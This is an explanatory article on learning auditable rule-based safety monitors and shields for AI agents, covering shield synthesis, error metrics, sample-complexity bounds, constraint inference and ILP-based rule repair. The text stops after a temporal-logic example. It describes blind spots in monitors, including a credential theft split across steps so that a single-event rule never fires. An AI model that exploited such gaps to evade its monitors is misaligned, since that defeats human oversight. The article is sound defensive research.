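# Learning auditable symbolic safety rules from agent experience

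## What a readable safety monitor is and how it is judged

A safety monitor is a program that watches an AI agent and judges whether what the agent is doing, or is about to do, is dangerous. The agent may be a household robot, a driving program or a language model with access to a file system. At each step, the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the world moves to a new state. A trace is the ordered record of the states, actions and outcomes in one run. Some monitors only raise an alarm. A monitor that also blocks the dangerous action, or replaces it with a safer one, is called a shield.

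A safety monitor needs a list of what counts as dangerous. For an agent with many tools, this list is long and changes whenever the tools do, so much research tries to learn it from agent traces instead of writing it by hand. The result may be a set of rules that a person can read and edit, or a neural network whose verdicts nobody can trace back to readable conditions. The choice between them depends on how much accuracy the readable rules lose, if any, and on whether people understand them.

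Readable rules are built from predicates, which are named yes-or-no properties of a state or action, such as "deletes files". The full set of predicates available for building rules is called the vocabulary. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou et al., 2026), a system that revises safety rules for language-model agents, uses between 16 and 24 predicates per domain, each a small program that returns true or false for one event in a trace. One example rule combines two predicates and fires when a command is destructive and its target is not a temporary file. *AutoSpec* counts a trace as unsafe if any rule fires on any event in it, because a human reviewer often knows that a session went wrong without knowing which action caused it.

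### One piece of knowledge in four forms

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car at position 3 approaching an obstacle at position 7. If the car holds its speed, it reaches position 5, and from there even braking ends in a collision within two steps. So when the car is less than five metres from the obstacle, only braking is safe.

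As a logic rule, the lesson is one line:

`dangerous if distance_under_5m and not braking`

Written as a decision tree, the monitor is a chain of questions. It first checks whether the obstacle is less than 5 m away, and if not, it allows the action. If the obstacle is that close, it checks whether the action is braking. It allows braking and blocks any other action. Each path that ends in "block" is a logic rule, so a small tree and a small rule set express the same content.

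In temporal logic, which adds operators for time, the lesson becomes `G(distance < 5 → braking)`, where G means "at every step". Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numerical thresholds and time intervals, so it can require braking to begin within half a second whenever the gap falls below five metres. A plain rule can include a deadline only if one of its predicates encodes it, which is how Ma and colleagues handle properties that depend on history. *EvoPlan* (2026) mined STL constraints from driving logs, including a requirement to stop on red and speed limits that depend on the lane.

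The neural network takes in the distance and the proposed action and returns a number, say 0.97 for "hold speed at four metres", which the monitor compares with a threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) trained such a network, called a safety critic, to estimate how likely a course of action is to stay safe, in a setting where the agent observes its coordinates and whether it is school time. An engineer would not find a "5" anywhere inside such a network. They could vary the distance and watch where the score crosses the threshold, but the number of cases to test grows quickly as inputs are added. Twenty yes-or-no inputs already have about a million combinations.

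On this toy problem, all four forms can return the same verdict for every input. They differ in how an engineer corrects a wrong verdict. If five metres is too short on a wet road, she adds a condition to the rule, the tree or the formula. With the network, she collects wet-road examples, retrains it, and then has to check which other verdicts changed.

### Shielding from a hand-written specification

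The first shields were computed from human input rather than learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017 preprint, presented in 2018) gave the formulation that most later work builds on. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, so it will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. People supply a temporal-logic specification of what must never happen and an abstraction, which is a coarse finite model of how the environment can respond. An algorithm computes the shield from these before the agent takes its first step.

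Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to one litre flows out per second, and between one and two flow in while the valve is open. After each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. With X for "at the next step" and one step per second, the specification is:

```
G(level > 0)
G(level < 100)
G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
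G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
```

The algorithm combines the specification and the abstraction into a game between the controller and its environment. It marks the states in which the specification has already failed, then works backwards, marking every state from which the environment can force a failure whatever the controller does. When no more states can be added, the unmarked states are safe, and the shield allows all and only the actions that are certain to lead to another safe state. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93. This limit follows from the three-second rule, although the specification never states it. An open valve can add six litres before the controller may close it, which would raise the level from 93 to 99, which is allowed, or from 94 to 100, which is not.

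A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that in both cases the agent never violates the specification as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, and that the shield blocks only actions it could not safely have allowed. They also named the main drawback, which is that someone must already have an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the technique's originators, describes the same limit. A shield can keep an agent out of every state that the model marks "collision", but it cannot correct a vision system that fails to recognise the object in front of it.

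Absolute safety is often out of reach anyway, since a gust of wind can always push a drone into a wall. Later shields therefore work with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action *a* in state *s* over *h* steps as

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · m(*s′*, *h* − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*, P is the chance that the action leads there, and m is the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state in the steps that remain. The shield permits the action if its risk stays at or below a threshold, for example 0.05 over 15 steps.

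The calculation gives the smallest chance of disaster because it assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, which the agent may not do. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the agent chooses at each of four steps between a harmless action and one with a 0.1 chance of disaster, and the chance of disaster over the whole run is capped at 0.1. The shield permits the risky action every time, because the run would stay within the cap if the agent chose only harmless actions from then on. An agent that takes the risky action all four times meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield for probabilistic safety can be both safe and maximally permissive, so better engineering will not remove the problem entirely.

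Few people use shields, despite the theory behind them. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to a lack of software connecting shields to the usual learning tools, and to the expertise needed to build the model.

### Learning the specification

One way to reduce that burden is to learn the model of the environment and leave the specification to people. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transition probabilities from samples and builds the shield for the worst case among the plausible values, so its guarantee holds with high confidence instead of with certainty. *RECREG* (2026) includes a mode that skips the environment model and estimates a safety critic directly. In both, a person still defines what "unsafe" means.

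Learning the specification means deriving that definition from data, usually because people can recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can formalise it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) addresses a user who knows the intended behaviour but cannot write it in temporal logic. The user labels traces and, when able, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it. Ma and colleagues use labels that users already produce when they approve or reject an agent's borderline tool calls.

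Learning the formula does not weaken a proof that a shield enforces it. But the formula itself may now be wrong, and there is no authoritative text to check it against, only labelled traces and human judgement. A learned rule is therefore judged partly by how often it errs on new traces and partly by whether a person can see where it errs. Errors can also come from the detectors that supply the rule's predicates. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023) observe in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, that methods which infer task descriptions from an agent's experience tend to assume these detectors are noise-free. If the detector for "pedestrian ahead" misses one pedestrian in ten, a rule that relies on it will miss them too, even if the rule itself is correct. Some hazards also leave nothing in the traces to learn from, which is a problem for learning theory.

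Hand-written rules can't be assumed reliable, so their errors need to be counted too, like those of learned rules. On test traces from agents that run code, the expert rule that Ma and colleagues started from caught 37 of 38 unsafe traces but also flagged 31 safe ones. Their expert rule for household robots raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe traces.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, and a rule flags 25, of which 16 are dangerous.

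| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 971 | 975 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, here 16 of 25, or 0.64. Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the rule flags, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. Accuracy would be nearly useless because a monitor that never flags anything is right on 98.0 per cent of the actions, almost as many as the rule's 98.7 per cent.

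Precision depends heavily on how rare danger is. If the same 20 dangerous actions were spread among 10,000, the same rule would raise about 92 false alarms instead of 9, and its precision would drop to 0.15. This matters when reading published results because test sets usually contain far more danger than ordinary work does. For example, about half of the traces that Ma and colleagues collected were unsafe. Results also depend on whether actions or whole traces are counted. A rule that wrongly fires on one safe action in a hundred will, if the errors are independent, flag about 14 per cent of safe traces that are fifteen actions long. In an unsafe trace, an alarm on the wrong action still counts as a correct detection.

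Coverage, which none of these figures capture, is the share of dangerous situations that a monitor's inputs and vocabulary let it tell apart from safe ones. Suppose three of the four dangerous actions that the rule missed have exactly the same predicate values as some safe actions. For example, the vocabulary might include "deletes files" and "target is a temporary file" but nothing about backups, so deleting a spare copy and deleting the only original have the same predicate values. No rule in this vocabulary can flag one without flagging the other. If the remaining 17 dangerous actions each differ from every safe action in at least one predicate, coverage is 17 of 20, or 0.85.

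This is not quite a ceiling on recall, since a rule can always catch the three by flagging their safe twins too. If there are forty such twins, the best rule that catches all 20 dangerous actions flags 60 actions in total, and its precision is one third. A maintainer can also use coverage to choose a repair. The fourth missed action needs a better rule, while the other three need a new predicate. Ma and colleagues suggest using the errors that remain after learning to find where the vocabulary is inadequate. Coverage measured on a finite sample is optimistic, though, because adding safe actions can only reveal more twins. For a network that reads raw sensor values, measured coverage will almost always be close to 1, because exact twins are rare among long lists of numbers. Such a network still can't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one when both produce the same readings.

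### Three meanings of "auditable"

An auditor is a person who checks whether a monitor's rules are right and fixes those that are wrong. Calling a monitor auditable can mean that this person can read its rules, predict what they will do, or find and repair their errors. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) draws a related distinction between transparency of the entire model, of its components, and of the training algorithm.

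Reading is the least demanding of these abilities, and one can test it by asking people to restate a rule in their own words. Short rules should pass this test, but most ordinary shields would fail it, even those built from a hand-written specification. As Rieder and colleagues point out, software typically stores shields as large lookup tables of permitted actions, with no reason given for any entry.

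Predicting a monitor's output is harder than reading the monitor. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured this as the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. In the water tank example, anyone who has learned the symbols can read the four lines, but a reader who skips the arithmetic will not foresee that the valve locks above 93. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether given temporal-logic constraints would always win a simple game, and the average score was 45 per cent.

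Finding errors in a rule takes knowledge that the rule doesn't contain. An auditor may correctly predict that the exception for temporary files will allow a certain deletion, but not know that another program keeps its only logs in that folder. Skill at predicting a model also doesn't guarantee skill at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found that people predicted a simple, visible model best, but that seeing a model's workings made them worse at correcting its large mistakes. A fair test would be to plant known faults in a rule set, count how many the auditors find, and then run the edited rules on new traces.

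The fresh traces are needed because repairs have side effects. Suppose an auditor adds an exception to the rule in the table that removes all nine false alarms but also lets through two of the 16 dangerous actions the rule used to catch. Precision rises to 1.00 and recall falls to 0.70. F1 rises from 0.71 to 0.82, even though the rule now misses six dangerous actions instead of four.

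## What theory says can be learned from experience

Suppose a learner finds a rule that agrees with every labelled example it has. How far to trust that rule on new cases depends on the number of examples and on how many other rules the learner could have chosen. Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *COS 511*, the notes to a Princeton course on machine learning theory, give the standard result:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

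Here m is the number of examples, H is the set of rules the learner may choose from, |H| is the number of rules in that set, and ln is the natural logarithm. The user picks ε, the highest acceptable error rate on new cases, and δ, the acceptable probability of ending up with a rule with a higher error rate, so δ = 0.05 means 95 per cent confidence. Slides from the University of Wisconsin credit the bound to Blumer and colleagues in 1987.

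Suppose the vocabulary has 20 predicates and each rule is a conjunction (a list of conditions that must all hold) of at most three literals. A literal is a predicate or its negation, such as "deletes files" or "target is not a temporary file". There are 9,921 such rules: one empty rule that flags everything, 40 rules with one literal, 760 with two and 9,120 with three. The natural logarithms of 9,921 and 1/0.05 are about 9.2 and 3.0, which add up to 12.2. An error rate of at most 5 per cent therefore requires 12.2/0.05, or about 244 examples, and an error rate of at most 0.1 per cent requires about 12,200.

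The chance that a rule that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of cases agrees with all 244 examples is at most 0.95²⁴⁴, or about 4 in a million. At most 9,921 rules are that bad, so the chance that any of them agrees with all the examples is below 4 per cent.

The error rate in the bound is one minus accuracy, so it is as misleading as accuracy when dangerous actions are rare. If 2 per cent of actions are dangerous, a rule that never fires has an error rate of only 2 per cent, which meets the 5 per cent limit. With the limit at 0.1 per cent, the rule can miss at most one dangerous action in twenty. The 12,200 examples needed for that limit are therefore closer to what a safety monitor needs, and about 244 of them would be dangerous.

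The bound also assumes that the examples are independent. It holds for any source of examples, but according to notes from the University of Washington, the training cases and the cases the monitor will check later must come from the same source. Agent data may not meet either assumption. Successive actions in one trace depend on each other, so it is safer to count traces rather than actions as examples. A new tool, or the shield itself, can lead the agent into situations that never occurred in the training traces.

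### What a small rule language buys and what it costs

The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of possible rules, so a richer language often requires fewer additional examples than one might expect. The table gives the number of examples needed for 5 per cent error at 95 per cent confidence.

| Rules the learner may choose from | Number of rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One conjunction of up to 3 literals, 20 predicates | 9,921 | 244 |
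| The same with 40 predicates | 82,241 | 287 |
| One conjunction of any length, 20 predicates | about 3.5 billion | 500 |
| Up to five conjunctions of up to 3 literals, 20 predicates | at most 9,921⁵ | 981 |
| Any yes-or-no function of 20 predicates | 2 to the power 1,048,576 | 14.5 million |

Doubling the vocabulary requires only 43 more examples, so a maintainer can add predicates to improve coverage without collecting much more data, although somebody still has to build and check the detectors. Learning is hopeless in the last row, where the learner can pick any function, because 20 predicates have only about a million combinations and the learner can learn nothing about a combination until it has seen it.

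Schapire demonstrated in class the danger of having many candidates. He asked his students to write down a 0 or a 1 for every whole number from 1 to 30, then compared their answers with "true" labels he had generated by coin flips. The student who did best on the first ten numbers got 20 per cent of them wrong, but got 40 per cent of the next ten wrong. With enough guesses, one will fit the training data reasonably well by chance.

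The same arithmetic applies to an opaque classifier. The Washington notes restate the bound in terms of the number of bits needed to write a rule down. One of the 9,921 conjunctions takes 14 bits. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits, for which the bound would require about 220 million examples. University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) gives a version for infinite sets of classifiers, which replaces the number of rules with the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the set can label in every possible way. These bounds give a number of examples that is always enough, but networks often do well with far fewer, so the bounds don't prove that a network needs more data than a rule set on any particular task.

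A small language may not be able to express the right rule. Suppose a hoist has two brakes, and lowering a load is dangerous when exactly one of them is released. No single conjunction expresses this, because "brake A released and brake B not released" covers only one of the two dangerous combinations. A learner that may return only one conjunction will therefore miss the other, however much data it has. Allowing it to return two solves the problem and raises the bound from 244 examples to 429. A missing predicate is worse, because no combination of the existing ones can make up for it.

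When no rule fits perfectly, because of a missing predicate or a mislabelled trace, a weaker guarantee applies. The Illinois notes give it as

m ≥ (1/(2ε²))(ln |H| + ln(2/δ))

With this many examples, each rule's error on the training data lies within ε of its true error. For the 9,921 conjunctions, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 2,600 examples. A margin of 0.1 points takes about 6.4 million, because halving the margin quadruples the number of examples needed. A few wrong labels can therefore mean that certifying a rule takes far more examples, even if the learner still finds the right one.

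### Hazards too rare to appear in the data

A hazard that occurs in one trace in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being missing from 1,000 independent traces, and a 5 per cent chance of being missing from 3,000. In general, a hazard with frequency *p* takes about 3/*p* traces to appear at least once with 95 per cent probability. This is the sample bound for a single candidate, since ln(1/0.05) is about 3.

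No choice of learner avoids this. If two worlds differ only in whether the hazard exists, 1,000 traces from the world with the hazard will contain no sign of it in 37 per cent of cases, and a learner given those traces cannot distinguish the two worlds. A neural network might still flag the hazard because it resembles some danger in the training data, and a broad rule might also cover it, but neither would be based on evidence about this particular hazard. Readable rules do make it easier to add the hazard later. An engineer who hears about it from a colleague can write a rule without any traces, provided the vocabulary has the right predicates, but she would have to find or create examples to teach a network.

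Real systems have many rare hazards. If a system has ten independent hazards, each occurring in one trace in 1,000, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one is missing from 3,000 traces. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 5,300 traces.

One example of a hazard is also far from enough to learn a rule for it. Each predicate is either true or false in the dangerous state, so 1,351 of the 9,921 conjunctions hold there. Safe examples eliminate the conjunctions that also hold in safe states, but some of those left may describe only incidental features of that run, such as the time of day. Engineers can get more examples by provoking or simulating the hazard, but the training data then no longer has the same mix of cases as ordinary work, so they have to measure precision again on traces that do.

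### Why safe behaviour leaves the constraint open

Dangerous traces are scarce partly because people try not to produce them. Constraint learning instead uses demonstrations of acceptable behaviour to infer what the demonstrator was avoiding. This is difficult because many different constraints are compatible with the same behaviour.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) counts the forbidden regions that are consistent with a set of demonstrations in a small case. A demonstrator crosses a 5-by-5 grid by the shortest path that avoids a forbidden U-shaped region. Before any demonstration, each of the 25 squares may be safe or forbidden, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible regions. Four demonstrations show that the squares they cross are safe. Eight squares remain uncrossed, so 2⁸, or 256, regions are still possible.

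To narrow the regions further, the learner has to use the demonstrator's goal. If she was looking for the shortest path, any path on the grid shorter than hers must cross at least one forbidden square, or she would have taken it. This reduces the 256 regions to three. Further demonstrations cannot distinguish these three, because they differ only over two squares and no task has a shorter path that crosses just one of them.

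Chou and colleagues also proved that the learner can be certain only about forbidden states within one step of the forbidden region's edge. To show that a state is forbidden, the learner needs a path that is better than the demonstrator's and on which every other state is known to be safe. Such a path can go at most one step into the region. Knowing the states near the edge may be enough for an agent that moves in the same way as the demonstrator, since it must pass through them to get further inside, but an agent that takes longer steps could skip them.

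A constraint inferred from behaviour is only as reliable as the assumption about what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose a driver takes a route that is four minutes longer than the one over a bridge. If she wanted to arrive as early as possible, the bridge must be forbidden. If she wanted a view of the river, her choice is no evidence that it is. She may also simply dislike bridges enough to accept a four-minute delay. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this ambiguity between a prohibition and a dislike is general. Under its assumptions, behaviour that is best under a constraint is also best without any constraint if a suitable penalty is subtracted from the reward. The two explanations can predict different behaviour when circumstances change. If roadworks make the detour 40 minutes longer, a driver with a mild dislike of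 bridges will cross, but a driver who knows that the bridge is unsafe will not. According to the paper, a reward containing such a penalty may not carry over to a different environment or to different safety constraints.

Demonstrators also make mistakes. If the learner knows only that a driver's 22-minute route takes at most 10 per cent longer than the fastest safe one, it can infer that routes under 20 minutes are unsafe, but not that a 21-minute route is, because the driver may have overlooked it.

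Most methods avoid the question by assuming that the reward is known. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier work for this assumption and for treating all demonstrators as one type of expert. It tries to separate individual preferences from the constraints that everyone shares. The main method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) still needs a known reward, because it generates artificial unsafe examples by looking for behaviour that would have earned more reward than the demonstration.

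Even when the reward is known, several constraints can fit the demonstrations, so the learner needs a way to choose among them. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, observe that earlier methods often forbid everything the expert did not do. A monitor using such a constraint would constantly raise false alarms on any new task. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), the usual aim is to find the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most likely. Finding this set exactly is intractable, so learners add constraints greedily. A minimal set keeps false alarms down but will miss any danger that the learner did not need to assume to explain the demonstrations.

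More varied demonstrations narrow the choice of constraints. Kim and colleagues show that a constraint becomes fully identifiable, up to scale, when there are as many expert policies as pairs of states and actions. Each expert must also give up some reward to satisfy the constraint, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. For a grid of 25 squares with eight possible moves, this takes 200 experts. They consider this too demanding and prove a weaker result. If future tasks come from the same source as the demonstrated ones, a learned constraint can keep the agent about as safe as the experts on average. The number of demonstrated tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, much as in the sample bound. Because the guarantee holds only on average, the constraint may still fail on a rare task.

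### Failure states and points of no return

Even if these problems are solved, with known rewards and plenty of varied demonstrations, the learner generally recovers something larger than the constraint the experts had in mind (for example, "do not hit the tree"). Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*.

The failure set contains the states in which the failure has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which the agent cannot avoid failure under the worst possible disturbances, such as wind. It includes the failure set, as well as states such as the car being ten metres from the tree but going too fast to stop or turn.

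A safe expert never enters the failure set. She also never enters the tube, because from there she could not guarantee staying out of the failure set. The best behaviour is therefore the same whether she is trying to avoid only the failure set or the whole tube, and a learner cannot tell which from any number of safe demonstrations.

The second part of the proof shows which of them the learner returns. The learner begins with no constraint and trains an agent that seeks reward but also acts randomly enough to reach every state occasionally. It then trains a classifier to separate the states this agent visits from those the expert visits. The classifier's score for a state is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's visiting rate to the expert's, which is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert occasionally visits every state outside the tube, the states with infinite scores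 are exactly those in the tube. With many tasks, no single expert has to visit all the safe states, as long as the demonstrations together cover them. If the demonstrations miss some safe states, the learner will wrongly forbid those too.

Qadri and colleagues checked the result with a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle. One version of the car could change speed and turn quickly, and the other had less than half that control. They trained on about 200 demonstrations for each. The obstacle was the same, but the less agile car had a larger tube. The learned constraints resembled the two tubes, with errors that Qadri and colleagues attribute to gaps in the demonstrations.

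A braking example shows why this matters for a monitor. A vehicle moving at speed *v* that can slow down by *a* metres per second every second needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. Let a car have *a* = 8 and a loaded truck *a* = 4, and let failure mean hitting a wall ahead. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres and the truck 50. Safe demonstrations by the car never show it closer than 25 metres at that speed, so the learned rule is:

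`dangerous if gap < v² / 16`

From the truck's demonstrations, the same learner would get `v² / 8`. At 20 metres per second, the verdicts are:

| Gap to the wall | Can the car stop? | Can the truck stop? | Car's rule | Truck's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | yes | yes | allow | allow |
| 40 m | yes | no | allow | flag |
| 20 m | no | no | flag | flag |

Each rule is correct for the vehicle that produced it. In the truck, the car's rule gives no warning at 40 metres, although the truck would hit the wall at about 9 metres per second even if it braked fully from there. In the car, the truck's rule gives a false alarm at the same distance. An auditor cannot tell from the number 16 that it describes the car's brakes, and might well approve the rule for the whole fleet.

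The harm done by a wrong rule depends on how it is used. A monitor that checks only the current state against the car's rule will warn the truck too late. If the truck instead plans its whole path to avoid the car's forbidden region, it has to start braking at 50 metres, the correct distance. Qadri and colleagues analyse this second use, where the main drawback of transferring a rule is excessive caution. A car that plans with the truck's rule also starts braking at 50 metres, twice as early as necessary. If a task starts inside the transferred region, no permitted plan exists.

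The water-tank shield in the previous section, with its limit of 93 litres, also kept the controller out of states from which failure was unavoidable. But its specification and its model of the valve were separate inputs, whereas a constraint learned from demonstrations combines the two in one number. If the valve were faster, an engineer would change the model and recompute the limit. The same is true of shields computed from learned environment models.

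Qadri and colleagues suggest two ways to separate them again. The first is to collect demonstrations from agents with different dynamics and keep only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. With the car and the truck, this returns the car's rule, because the region it forbids lies entirely within the truck's. The method needs at least one very agile demonstrator, or several that are agile in different ways. The second is to learn from features that don't depend on the dynamics. For a rule learner, this means choosing a better predicate. If the vocabulary contains "gap is shorter than own stopping distance", and each vehicle calculates that for itself, the car and the truck produce the same rule and can exchange it safely.

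### Asking a person to choose between rules

Random examples are often uninformative because most of them fit every rule still under consideration. A learner that can ask questions can choose cases on which the candidate rules disagree. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* does this for temporal-logic formulas. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far. It then takes its preferred formula and another candidate, searches for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the user to label it. Either answer eliminates one of the two. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the other candidate without asking.

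In the paper's example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. At one point, the learner's top-ranked formula requires only that every pickup eventually be followed by a delivery. To distinguish this formula from the correct one, the learner shows the user a trace with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the trace, which eliminates the top-ranked formula. The user also gives a hint in ordinary language that a pickup should lead to a delivery. With the hint, the learner needs 16 labels, including the two it starts with, compared with 20 without the hint.

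If the right formula is on the list and the search for traces is complete, the learner will find it or an equivalent one. The proved limit on the number of questions is one fewer than the number of non-equivalent candidates, because an answer may eliminate only one. In practice, most answers eliminate many candidates. For the largest targets, the learner generated up to 5.1 million formulas and needed about 21 labels on average. The sample bound would require about 370 random examples for a list of that length, and would guarantee only that the error is at most 5 per cent.

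The learner identified all 36 targets in the experiments in every run when it compared its leading candidate with every rival. However, a program simulated the user and never mislabelled a trace. When the learner used incorrect hints to narrow the list of candidates, it found the right formula in only 58 to 74 of 100 runs on unrestricted traces. It still found the target when incorrect hints only changed the order of the questions.

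Asking questions also helps with rare hazards, because the learner can construct a dangerous trace instead of waiting for one. The same paper shows that random traces are a poor substitute. In simulated environments, a faster version of the learner that compared only three rivals per round often stopped too early, leaving 135 wrong formulas across the runs. Random traces exposed only three of these within 60 tests and 21 within 300. The rest disagreed with the target on at most 0.2 per cent of random traces.

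Some candidate rules agree on every possible trace, so a learner cannot tell them apart by asking about real behaviour. In a simulated taxi, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver" agree in this way because the taxi cannot deliver someone it has not picked up. The car's rule has the same problem. Once the car is less than 25 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, every possible trace ends in a crash, so the same possible traces violate both "never hit the wall" and "never get that close at that speed". To separate these two rules, the learner would have to ask about something the car cannot do, such as stopping dead from full speed ten metres from the wall. A person who calls that trace safe has rejected the 25-metre rule as a general constraint, although 25 metres is still the right warning distance for that car.

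## Experiments that learn logic rules from labelled traces

Inductive logic programming (ILP) searches for logic rules that explain a set of labelled examples. An ILP task has four parts:

- The background knowledge *B* contains facts that the learner takes as given, such as which files each command touched.
- The positive examples *E*⁺ are cases in which the property to be learned holds. For a safety monitor, these are the dangerous cases.
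- The negative examples *E*⁻ are cases in which it does not hold, here the safe ones.
- The hypothesis space contains every rule set that the learner may return.

The learner looks for a rule set *H* in the hypothesis space such that

```
B ∪ H ⊨ e    for every e in E⁺
B ∪ H ⊭ e    for every e in E⁻
```

where ⊨ means "logically implies". Together with the background facts, the rules must imply that every dangerous example is dangerous, and must not imply this of any safe one.

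Wahlig (2021), in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, illustrates the task with a classic puzzle about five eastbound and five westbound trains. The background knowledge lists each train's cars, with their length, wheels and roofs. One solution is:

`eastbound(A) :- has_car(A,B), short(B), two_wheels(B), roof_closed(B)`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and", so a train A is eastbound if it has a car B that is short and has two wheels and a closed roof. A and B are variables that can stand for any train and any car. The rules in the previous sections had no variables. Without variables, an engineer would need separate predicates for the first car, the second car and so on.

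The experiments below mostly use one of two ILP systems. Popper proposes a rule set, tests it on the examples and uses each failure to narrow the search. If a rule set flags a safe example, every more general one will flag it too, so Popper rules those out. If the rule set misses a dangerous example, Popper rules out every more specific one. ILASP, which Law, Russo and Broda (2018) describe in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, translates the whole learning task into a logic program whose solutions are rule sets. It is slower than systems that search approximately, but guarantees the best rule set by a chosen measure, such as the number of conditions.

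### Repairing expert rules with AutoSpec

AutoSpec, Ma and colleagues' system for revising rules, starts with rules written by experts. It uses ILASP to find which predicates would correct errors in those rules, rather than to write the rules.

In the running example, the expert rule flags every network call, and there are 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces. AutoSpec runs the rule on all 25 traces and collects the unsafe traces that the rule misses because it is too narrow, along with the false alarms, which are safe traces that it flags because it is too broad. AutoSpec then gives ILASP the missed unsafe traces as positive examples and the false alarms as negative ones. ILASP returns the smallest combination of predicates that separates the two groups.

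Next, AutoSpec turns these predicates into possible edits, using four operators:

| Operator | What it does to the rules | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | "A" becomes "A and B" | False alarms |
| Add an exception | "A" becomes "A and not B" | False alarms |
| Add a branch | A new rule joins the set | Missed dangers |
| Relax | "A and B" becomes "A" | Missed dangers |

Finally, it scores every edited rule set on all the labelled traces and keeps the one with the highest F1. It breaks ties in favour of higher precision, then fewer remaining errors, then fewer rules. It repeats the cycle until the score reaches a target, no edit improves it, or the round limit is reached.

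In the first round of the example, nine of the false alarms turn out to be package managers downloading software. AutoSpec adds an exception for them, which raises precision to 0.75. In the second round, it finds a script that steals credentials but reaches the network through a separate process, so the predicate for network calls is never true. ILASP picks out two other predicates that are true of this script, and AutoSpec adds them as a branch:

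`dangerous if (network_call and not package_manager) or (reads_credentials and contacts_outside_host)`

One edit is often not enough, because a new branch that catches a missed danger may also cause false alarms. AutoSpec therefore also tries several edits together. When Ma and colleagues restricted it to one edit at a time, F1 on the code traces fell from 0.98 to 0.72.

The procedure never lowers the score on the labelled traces, but it can stop at a rule set that no small edit improves, even if a very different one would be better. It also uses the same traces to suggest edits and to choose among them, so the score may rise partly because the rules fit chance patterns in those traces.

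### Dangers that spread over several steps

The last branch in the example works only if the script reads the credentials and contacts the outside host in the same event. AutoSpec's rules fire on single events. Suppose an agent instead reads the credentials at step 3 and contacts the host at step 7:

| | Reads credentials | Contacts outside host | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | true | false | false |
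| Step 7 | false | true | false |

The rule never fires, because its two conditions are never true together. Dropping either condition would catch the theft, but would also flag every reading of credentials or every contact with an outside host, both of which are routine. Ma and colleagues require the predicates in a branch to hold on one event, but in their explanation of the example, the predicates hold at different steps. The problem is easy to overlook in their code data, where a whole Python script counts as one event and the average trace has only 1.4 events.

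The simplest remedy is a predicate that depends on earlier steps, such as "has read credentials earlier in this session". The rule for step 7 is then an ordinary conjunction, but a programmer has to think of the pattern before the learner can use it.

Temporal logic expresses the order of events directly:

`G(reads_credentials → G not contacts_outside_host)`

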